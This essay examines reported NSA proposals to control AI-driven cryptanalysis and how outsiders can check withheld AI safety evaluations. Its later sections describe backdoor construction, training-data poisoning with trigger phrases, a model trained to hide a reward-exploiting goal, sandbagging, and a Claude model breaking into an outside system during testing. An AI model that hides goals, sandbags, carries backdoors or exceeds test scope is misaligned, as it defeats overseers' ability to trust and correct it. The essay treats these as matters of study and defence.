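The NSA's list could have a more innocent explanation. Matishak and Martin note that none of the algorithms it told operators to remove had approval for national security systems, and that the guidance does not say anyone has broken them. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that some former officials saw the government's moves as preparation for uncertainty. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Other experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity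 experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked encryption.

The best guess is still that 256-bit curves have a weakness, because Schneier's source and Prince's warning both suggest one, and Google has announced plans for Chrome to stop trusting certain P-256 signatures. If Valsorda is right, the weakness affects both P-256, which the NSA generated, and Curve25519, which many people adopted partly to avoid the NSA's curves. In that case, the NSA is very unlikely to have planted the weakness, since the agency had no part in designing Curve25519.

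It does not show that the NSA was unaware of it. Soghoian considers the central question to be whether the agency already knew, and says only people with access to classified information can answer that. The agency knew of differential cryptanalysis about 16 years before academics published it, so it may have known earlier here too, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

### The rules the NSA has proposed

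According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has shown AI companies a set of proposed rules, with three main parts:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography, and the NSA has no obvious power to regulate private research.

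None of the reports say how strict the NSA wants the first look to be. A company might only have to tell the NSA before it told anyone else, which would give the agency a head start but no power to block publication. It might also have to wait for the agency's permission, in which case it would in effect need a licence to publish.

Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will stop some criminals, but they will also hinder cryptographers who want to test a standard. A model cannot easily distinguish a graduate student looking for a flaw in ML-KEM from a thief, because both would ask for the same mathematics.

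Pausing this research is riskier while governments and companies are telling everyone to move quickly to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are much younger than the methods they replace. Researchers outside NIST broke the post-quantum candidates Rainbow and SIKE because they were free to attack them and publish the results. Anthropic tested the new standards in a similar way in its lattice papers, using one of the most powerful tools available. If only cleared staff at a few companies can do such work, the absence of announced flaws will give outsiders less reason to trust the standards.

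### How the proposals differ from the 1981 scheme

The NSA has asked to see cryptographic research before the public once before, in the voluntary scheme of 1981. The new proposals would give it much more control:

| | 1981 scheme | 2026 proposals, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rules | A study group of mostly academics and university administrators, in public | The NSA, which showed them privately to companies |
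| Who they cover | Authors of cryptography papers | People in the AI industry, and users of commercial models |
| When the NSA sees the work | When the author sends the paper to a journal | Before others see a significant finding |
| Clearance | None | Required for sensitive work |
| Effect on the research | None, since the review came afterwards | The NSA could decide who may do it |
| If the researcher disagrees | Appeal to a committee of five, or publish anyway | No appeal reported, and unclear whether a company could refuse |
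| The NSA's reasons | Explained to the author as far as possible | No duty to explain reported |

A first look would ensure that the NSA saw a damaging discovery before any journal referee did, which the 1981 scheme could not do. Clearances would help with authors who refused to take part, because a cleared researcher could face prosecution for publishing secret work.

The NSA also has fewer people to persuade than in 1981, when it had to win over dozens of independent professors, some of whom distrusted it. It can now speak to three companies that own the models and computers, employ the researchers and want the government's approval for their products. A request to them can stop work that no voluntary scheme for academics could have stopped.

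The 2026 proposals are better justified than the reviews of the 1980s in one respect. Most of the papers reviewed then contained nothing that worried the NSA, but now two companies say they have found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. Publishing the method before anyone can migrate could do real harm. That is a good reason to delay publishing an attack, but it doesn't explain why the public can't see the proposed rules, or why an appeal committee like the one in 1981 wouldn't work.

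### Reports of rejected models

VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He does not identify a model, company, date or source for this claim, and says it is "not entirely clear" why officials keep this scrutiny secret.

VandeHei may be counting the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June and the delay to GPT-5.6. Both were public, so the claim may contain little new. But "rejected" suggests that officials refused a model outright, which would be hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims any licensing power. The word could also mean something milder, such as officials telling a company that its safeguards needed more work.

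VandeHei's Axios article is sympathetic to the NSA, so he was not trying to embarrass the agency, and he evidently spoke to people close to the events. This is reason to investigate the claim of secret rejections further, but not enough to treat it as established. No company has confirmed such a rejection.

### Who should control the research

Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast broadcast on December 6 that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Elected governments have a better claim than companies to make such decisions. But Altman had good reason not to criticise officials in public, because OpenAI had to wait for the government's agreement before it could release GPT-5.6.

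OpenAI's joint statement with Anthropic leans against slowing research. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and points out that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". Reuters saw this as a hint of tension with the government.

According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. This is a stronger argument for a pause than the hope that nobody else will make the same discoveries, because thieves can't take attacks that haven't been developed. But the pause came after the first discoveries, which could still be stolen. Better security at the companies would protect those, and the companies say they have tightened it. Giving the NSA a first look at new findings would add to the risk, because the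 agency would hold copies and has already had its EternalBlue exploit stolen.

Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. Past cases only partly support him. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves for about 16 years, but academics rediscovered public-key cryptography within a few years of its discovery by GCHQ's mathematicians. AI will probably shorten such monopolies, since two companies have already found weaknesses separately and a third was making progress.

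The time available also looks short. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. Those estimates concern general ability, so they may be wrong for cryptography. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know more about the danger than almost anyone, do not expect to finish replacing their own vulnerable systems until the first half of 2027. If they finish in June, they will have taken about eight months from the reported start of Anthropic's pause, more than twice the estimated lead. Most organisations will take longer, so a pause could protect them for only part of the time they need.

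In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limiting researchers' ability to find flaws would leave Americans more exposed, and cites Clipper and Dual EC. Both cases show why outsiders should be free to test what the NSA recommends, but they are less helpful on the hardest question here, which is what to do with a working attack on something that billions of people already use. Castro's answer is responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell those who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. For ordinary software, the delay is often about 90 days. When the fix requires replacing cryptography across the internet, the delay could last years, and someone has to decide when it ends.

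Foreign cryptographers would lose the most from the clearance rule. The US government normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. American AI companies employ experts from around the world, and would have to seek exemptions for the non-Americans or reserve important research for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-Americans' own work and forbid them to see it.

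Keeping foreign experts out of American companies would damage American security as well as careers. Foreign cryptographers designed AES, broke SIKE, and did much of the work behind ML-KEM. Experts who are shut out can work for those companies' competitors, where the NSA would get no first look.

### Prior restraint and the Bernstein case

American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, which is stopping someone from publishing rather than punishing them afterwards. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying it. The Justice Department warned in 1978 that using the arms export rules to stop cryptographers from publishing their own ideas would be unconstitutional, but no court had yet ruled on this.

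*Bernstein v. United States* is the main precedent. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and in 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that the program was a munition and that he needed an export licence even to post it online for other researchers. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

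Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code, the human-readable form of a program, as speech. Later that year, she ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The government moved the rules to the Commerce Department, and Patel struck down the new version too.

In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with her, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The rules let officials refuse a licence on vague national security grounds. An application could wait indefinitely if officials referred it to the president, and an applicant could not challenge a final refusal in court.

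The NSA's reported proposals could have the same defects. If companies needed permission to publish a finding, the agency faced no deadline, and nobody could appeal, a court that followed this reasoning would probably strike the system down. The case for protection might even be stronger than Bernstein's, because a mathematical paper on a weakness is plainly speech, whereas the government could argue that his program was also a tool.

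But *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often assume. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The district court dismissed the remaining claims in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the rules against Bernstein. Patel's rulings do not bind any other court. A federal appeals court in Ohio agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

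Courts also sometimes let the government block publication when the danger seems great enough. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on a law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, but Congress has passed no such law for cryptography. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Soghoian expects a similar outcome for AI-powered code-breaking.

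The NSA could avoid much of this problem through the clearances, because people who receive one sign an agreement not to disclose secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a similar agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. A company researcher who accepted a clearance might have far less freedom to publish than Bernstein did as a student.

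Classification is less straightforward. Under the rules that President Obama set in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it. A discovery that a company makes with its own money and staff does not obviously qualify. It could qualify if the company agreed to do the work for the government, so the company's consent matters a great deal.

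A pause in research raises a further difficulty because a company that stops work has nothing to publish yet, while Bernstein had already written a program. Courts have protected scientific publication much more clearly than the experiments that precede it, and the government could argue that a limit on running certain computations regulates conduct rather than speech.

The companies could object that the request was not truly voluntary. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors notices about titles it disliked, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The court treated this as informal censorship. An AI company that had seen the government take Fable 5 off the market could make a similar argument about the NSA's request. It would have to be willing to sue the government on a matter of national security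 and show that officials had used a threat. No company has sued over the request so far.

### The NSA learns first

The NSA is a reasonable place to report a weakness in cryptography, since it has more relevant expertise than any other part of the US government. But a new attack on elliptic curves could help the agency intercept communications. A first-look rule would give it this advantage with every important finding before the people who could fix the weakness knew about it. It is unclear whether the government has put the current weaknesses through its process for deciding when to disclose flaws, or would do so with later ones.

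The strongest evidence in the agency's favor is that it told people to stop using the vulnerable methods. An agency that cared only about interception would have kept quiet. The NSA (2026) had also announced new measures to move national security systems to post-quantum cryptography on October 1, two months before the warning. Its joint statement with CISA and the White House addressed everyone, including the private companies that the NSA has no duty to protect.

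This evidence is good but limited. The NSA lost less from the warning than it may seem, because the weaknesses were unlikely to stay secret for long. Two companies had found weaknesses separately, a foreign laboratory might do the same, and rumours were already spreading. The agency can also urge Americans to migrate while still collecting messages from foreigners who haven't. Migration takes years and doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded, so if the NSA has stored traffic that relies on a weak curve, it may be able to read that traffic long after the curve has gone out of use.

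Keeping the names of the weak algorithms secret may slow down attackers, but it also leaves a hospital or bank with limited staff unable to tell whether to replace its elliptic curves or its RSA keys first. Prince advised assuming that both were unsafe, which is cautious but expensive.

The NSA's conduct in December looks more like protection than exploitation. But other researchers could have revealed the weakness anyway, so keeping it secret might have been pointless. That pressure helps keep an agency honest even when nobody can inspect its files. The NSA's conduct in this case is therefore a poor guide to what it would do with a discovery that only one company had made. The proposed rules would make such discoveries more common, because fewer people could look for weaknesses and those who found one would have to tell the NSA first. The agency would be especially tempted to keep a weakness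 secret if it mainly affected foreign systems.

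## How far outsiders can check a safety claim when evidence is withheld

AI companies also keep safety evidence secret, often without any agency asking them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published two reviews and a longer assessment of Anthropic's work in October and November 2026. Its staff saw a lot of material that the public can't see, and Anthropic decided how much of it they could publish.

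METR comes fairly close to being an independent evaluator. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and does not charge the companies it studies, though they give it access and free use of their models. It still depends on the companies for that access.

### What METR saw and what it could print

The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims of their own. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

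Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the company's other evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public report led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. Readers now know that the public report was too flattering on this point, but they can't see the examples to judge how much that matters.

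METR's November work was more thorough. It examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which affects safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not ask to try those models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

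In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. Readers can inspect the benchmark analysis, which gives anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumptions, but they can't inspect much of the rest. METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

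METR also compared the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. On November 10 the company said in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

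The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was more reassuring than the private version. In both reviews, the withheld material made METR more worried about a particular point without changing its view that the overall risk was low.

Readers have some reasons to trust METR's verdict without seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so the data apparently changed their minds. METR has also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes to the public version. However, Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a finding that its models were improving twice as fast might have pleased some investors.

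METR's terms give it a modest but useful right to reveal that a redaction existed and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR could therefore tell readers of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that no redactions mattered to its conclusions apart from those it noted. The federally funded assessors proposed for the NSA's tests would probably not be allowed to say even that much.

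Access can also help when the public sees none of the material. In August, while collecting test records to show METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed. Those records led Anthropic to a fourth incident in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search from about 141,000 records to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

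### Should evaluators publish evidence or verdicts?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers will always have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but Cotra thinks they should not also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions, because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Publishing evidence also lets others evaluate the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

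Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. The second reason is a reasonable safety argument if faster progress is dangerous. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons and offers evaluators deeper access as a substitute for publication. By then, the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

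Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but wants Congress to demand the full version. Congress could compel Anthropic to hand it over, a power METR lacks. The public might still see only another conclusion, without the evidence behind it.

### What a reader can learn from silence

METR at least told readers that some evidence was missing. After a classified evaluation, readers may see no public statement at all, and how much they can infer from that depends on how often the evaluator would have spoken up if it had found a problem.

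Suppose that 10% of models have a serious flaw, that tests find 80% of those flaws, and that a sound model never fails a test. Of 1,000 tested models, 900 are sound and 100 are flawed. The tests catch 80 of the flawed ones and miss 20. A reader who hears nothing about a model knows only that it belongs to the group without a published finding:

| Share of findings withheld | Flaws published | Models with no published finding | Flawed models among them | Chance that a silent case is flawed |
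|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 920 | 20 | 20 ÷ 920 = 2.2% |
| Half | 40 | 960 | 60 | 60 ÷ 960 = 6.3% |
| All | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |

If the evaluator publishes everything it finds, a reader who sees no reported flaw can lower their estimate of the chance of one from 10% to 2.2%. If the evaluator publishes nothing, that estimate should stay at 10%, however good the tests were.

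Withholding half the findings harms the reader as much as using a test half as good. A test that found only 40% of flaws, with every finding published, would also leave 60 flawed models among 960. The evaluator that withholds findings still knows about the 40 flawed models it didn't disclose, but the reader doesn't. The same arithmetic applies if an evaluator announces "no serious flaw found" for half of the flawed models it catches.

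The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Repairs.** If developers fix every flaw that testers report to them, only the 20 missed flaws remain among the 1,000 models, or 2%, even if nobody publishes anything. Secrecy does little harm in that case. But an agency that wants to use a flaw may not report it.
- **Severity.** Evaluators don't withhold findings at random. The most dangerous ones are the likeliest to stay secret, so the flaws behind a silence may be worse than the published ones.
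- **Unknown rates.** A reader rarely knows what share of findings an evaluator withholds, or how many flaws its tests miss. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.
- **False alarms.** Real tests sometimes fail a sound model, which gives evaluators an honest reason to check a finding before they publish it.

Readers also can't take silence about a model as reassurance unless they know that someone tested it.

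### Could someone alter the model itself?

The example so far has assumed that flaws are accidental, but someone could also put one in a model deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish crude sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from backdoors, which make it misbehave when its input contains a trigger. They also describe "secret loyalties", in which a model would work for an attacker's goals without any trigger, though they think today's models aren't capable of this.

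Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can find certain backdoors, and gave two ways to build them.

The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. Take a model that approves or rejects loans:

1. The attacker adds a small checker to the model.
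2. The checker looks at unimportant details of each application, such as the last digits of the sums of money, and tests whether they form a valid signature for the rest of the application.
3. If they don't, the original model decides as usual.
4. If they do, the applicant gets whatever decision the attacker wants.

A tester who can only submit applications and read the decisions would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. Suppose a random application has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of carrying a valid signature. A tester who tried a billion applications a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of triggering the backdoor. Smarter testing wouldn't help as long as nobody can forge the signatures. But someone who can inspect the model's internals might well notice the part that checks signatures.

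The second method withstands even that inspection. It applies to a simple kind of model that learns how to weight features built from a large set of random numbers. An honest trainer draws those numbers from an ordinary bell curve, while a dishonest one uses a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden pattern along one secret direction. Someone who knows the direction can reverse the model's answer by changing an input slightly along it. Others could read the entire model and its training data without being able to tell whether the trainer was honest. To find out, they would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is too hard, from the same broad family as the problems behind ML-KEM.

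This resembles the case of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, whose constants looked the same whether or not their designer kept the secret number. The similarity suggests a similar precaution: generating the random numbers for training in a way that the trainer can't control and others can check.

The proof has limits. The second method does not cover large language models, which developers train very differently. The first works with any model in principle, but its backdoor is undetectable only to people who can't look inside the model. A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. For example, randomly changing the last digits of the numbers in each loan application would spoil the signature, unless the attacker had allowed for that. This is harder with text or computer code, where small changes can alter the meaning.

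An attacker may not need access to the company, because much of the text that language models learn from comes from the public internet, where an attacker can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested how many poisoned documents an attack would need. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

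With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever they saw the trigger. With 100, the attack was unreliable. The surprise was that larger models didn't need more poison, although they trained on far more clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or word fragments. The largest model trained on about 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

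Gibberish is easy to notice and not very useful to a spy. The result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to write subtly insecure code, or that the effect would survive the later training that makes a model polite and cautious. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the company's filters. But the result does make it unsafe to assume that a few bad documents will have no effect among billions of good ones. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case in which a security researcher planted text in public code repositories and later used it to get around the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

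### Auditors look for a hidden objective

Auditors are much more likely to find such a change when they have better access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it.

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, by exploiting their mistakes. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such mistakes. One supposed mistake was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them. The model then learned to exploit some of these mistakes, for example by adding chocolate to unsuitable dishes. It also began exploiting others that it had only read about. Finally, the researchers trained it not to reveal its goal when asked.

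Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model. Three of them had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal by probing the model's behaviour, searching the data and using tools that pick out concepts from its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model requests and did not find the goal.

This was a single exercise with four teams, so it can't give a reliable success rate. It was also easier than a real audit in some ways, because real auditors wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and a careful attacker wouldn't leave them documents explaining the goal. Still, an outside researcher with an ordinary account is in much the same position as the team that failed.

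Models that hide their abilities may be harder to catch. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained some models to do badly on tests on purpose, and another team tried to tell them from models that were simply weaker. The second team couldn't do this reliably. Further training on correct answers often restored a model's full abilities, but it could also improve an honest model, making it look as if it had been hiding them. To use this method, a tester needs permission to retrain the model, which a user account alone doesn't provide.

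No public evidence shows that the NSA or any other intelligence agency has altered a frontier model. An agency would have practical reasons to hesitate, because companies replace their models every few months, so it would have to repeat the work, and discovery would badly damage an industry that its government wants to promote. But for most of the time that the CIA owned Crypto AG, there was no public proof of that either. The evidence so far supports treating an altered model only as a possibility to guard against.

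Companies have published little about how they would rule out deliberately engineered misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from it is low, but covers it in less than a page. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that teams from US intelligence agencies test how well AI companies protect their systems from tampering. These teams would be very good at this, but they would also learn how best to break in, so a company should want a civilian body to hold the results and confirm that the company had fixed every weakness.

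### Saying who had access

The easiest remedy is to publish a list of every organization that had privileged access to a model. Each entry should give the dates of access, the model version, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the organization was only testing the model or also using it. A customer could then see whether the NSA was both evaluating a model and hacking with it, though not what the agency found in its evaluation.

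METR's redaction statements are a good addition. A tester could disclose whether anyone had removed material from its report, who had removed it, and whether the report's conclusions depended on the removed material. This would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. A list of organisations holding copies of a model, however, would help thieves find one, so companies could withhold exact locations.

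Outsiders can't easily tell when such a list is incomplete. One organization may pass its access to another, as apparently happened when the NSA's British counterparts got Mythos through UK AISI. The list should therefore cover everyone who used the model, including those who never signed an agreement with the company. An auditor could compare the list with the company's access logs, but those wouldn't cover a copy running on an agency's own computers.

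### Committing to results in advance

An evaluator can prove that it has not changed a secret report since a certain date, without revealing the report. It puts the report through a hash function to get a short string of characters. Under the widely used function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The evaluator would:

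1. Write its report and add a long random number to the end.
2. Publish the hash of the whole file, with the date.
3. Release the file later, so that anyone can hash it and compare the result.

The random number matters because some reports are easy to guess. Without it, if the file contained only the word "passed" or "failed", a reader could hash both words and see which one matched.

Publishing a hash in advance takes almost no effort and would suit the NSA's classified threshold. If the agency did this for its benchmark and threshold before testing, an inspector or judge with a clearance could later confirm that it had not moved the threshold to help or harm a particular company. People without clearances could at least see how often the benchmark or threshold changed.

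A hash can't prove that a report was honest or force anyone to release it. A dishonest evaluator could publish hashes of two opposite reports and later release the more convenient one. To prevent this, evaluators should publish a numbered list of their hashes and explain any whose report they never release.

### Publishing after a delay

Hashes of withheld evidence are most useful when a date is set for publishing that evidence. The delay gives a company time to repair a flaw, and after a year or two many of its trade secrets will be out of date. Once the evidence is published, outsiders can check the evaluator's reasoning and judge whether to believe its next verdict.

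Delayed publication does less for people deciding whether to use the model now. Someone who buys access in June gets little protection from a report that comes out the following June, when the company may have replaced the model twice. Some findings, such as a method of making a biological weapon, also stay dangerous long after the model that produced them has been withdrawn.

The main danger is that the publication date keeps being postponed. One safeguard is to publish automatically on the due date unless someone outside the agency and the company approves an extension. That person should have to sign the extension, give a reason and set a new date. Even if the reason stayed secret, outsiders could count the extensions.

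### A second evaluator in another country

Another government might publish what the first one withheld. In the earlier example, suppose that two evaluators catch the same 80 flawed models and each independently withholds half its findings. On average, both withhold the finding for only 20 models. The tests missed another 20, so 40 of the 940 models without a published finding are flawed, or 4.3%, compared with 6.3% for a single evaluator.

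The second evaluator may also find flaws that the first missed. If each detects 80% of flawed models and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4 of the 100 flawed models.

Those gains depend on the two being independent. If they agree to withhold the same 40 findings, the chance goes back to 6.3%, and the second statement makes readers more confident without adding information. Britain is the obvious second country because UK AISI already has the skills, but GCHQ and the NSA are close partners, and the institute depends on American companies and perhaps the US government for access. A government with fewer ties to Washington would be more likely to disagree with it but less likely to get access to the model.

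A second country may also choose to benefit from a secret rather than reveal it, as Swiss intelligence did with Crypto AG's weak encryption machines. A foreign evaluator should therefore be a civilian body with the right to publish and no duty to pass findings to intelligence agencies. Using one still creates another copy of the evidence, and sometimes of the model, that could be stolen.

### Showing that the released model is the tested one

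None of these remedies helps customers much if the company sells a different model from the one it gave the testers. British inspectors faced a similar problem with Huawei's equipment.

For an open-weight model the check is simple. The evaluator publishes a hash of the weights it tested, and anyone who downloads the model can compare. A closed model stays on the company's computers, so customers can't hash it themselves. Some chips can do it for them through remote attestation:

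1. The evaluator publishes the hash of the weights and software it tested.
2. When the company's server starts, its chip hashes what the server has loaded.
3. The chip signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

The customer then has to trust the chip instead of the AI company's word, which is usually an improvement, but not always a large one. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted keys that let them forge the chip's signatures. An AI company could do the same, since its servers are in its own buildings. An agency could also ask a chip manufacturer for help. Intel's version uses signatures based on P-256, the elliptic curve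 that may now be weak, so it will need replacing if the reports are right.

With a mathematical proof, customers would not have to trust the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company convinces a customer that an answer came from weights with a particular hash, without revealing the weights. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, which is much too slow for every answer a chatbot gives. A company could instead prove a small random sample of its answers, as long as customers chose the sample after receiving the answers. Otherwise the company could use the tested model only for the answers it knew would be checked.

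Even if the weights match, the company can make the product more dangerous by changing the model's hidden instructions, the filters around it or the tools it can use. The published hash would have to cover these as well. Companies often adjust their filters, sometimes within hours of discovering an attack, so they would need a way to publish urgent changes first and have someone test them afterwards.

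Even a perfect match shows only that customers are getting what the evaluator examined. If the tested model had a backdoor, so does theirs.
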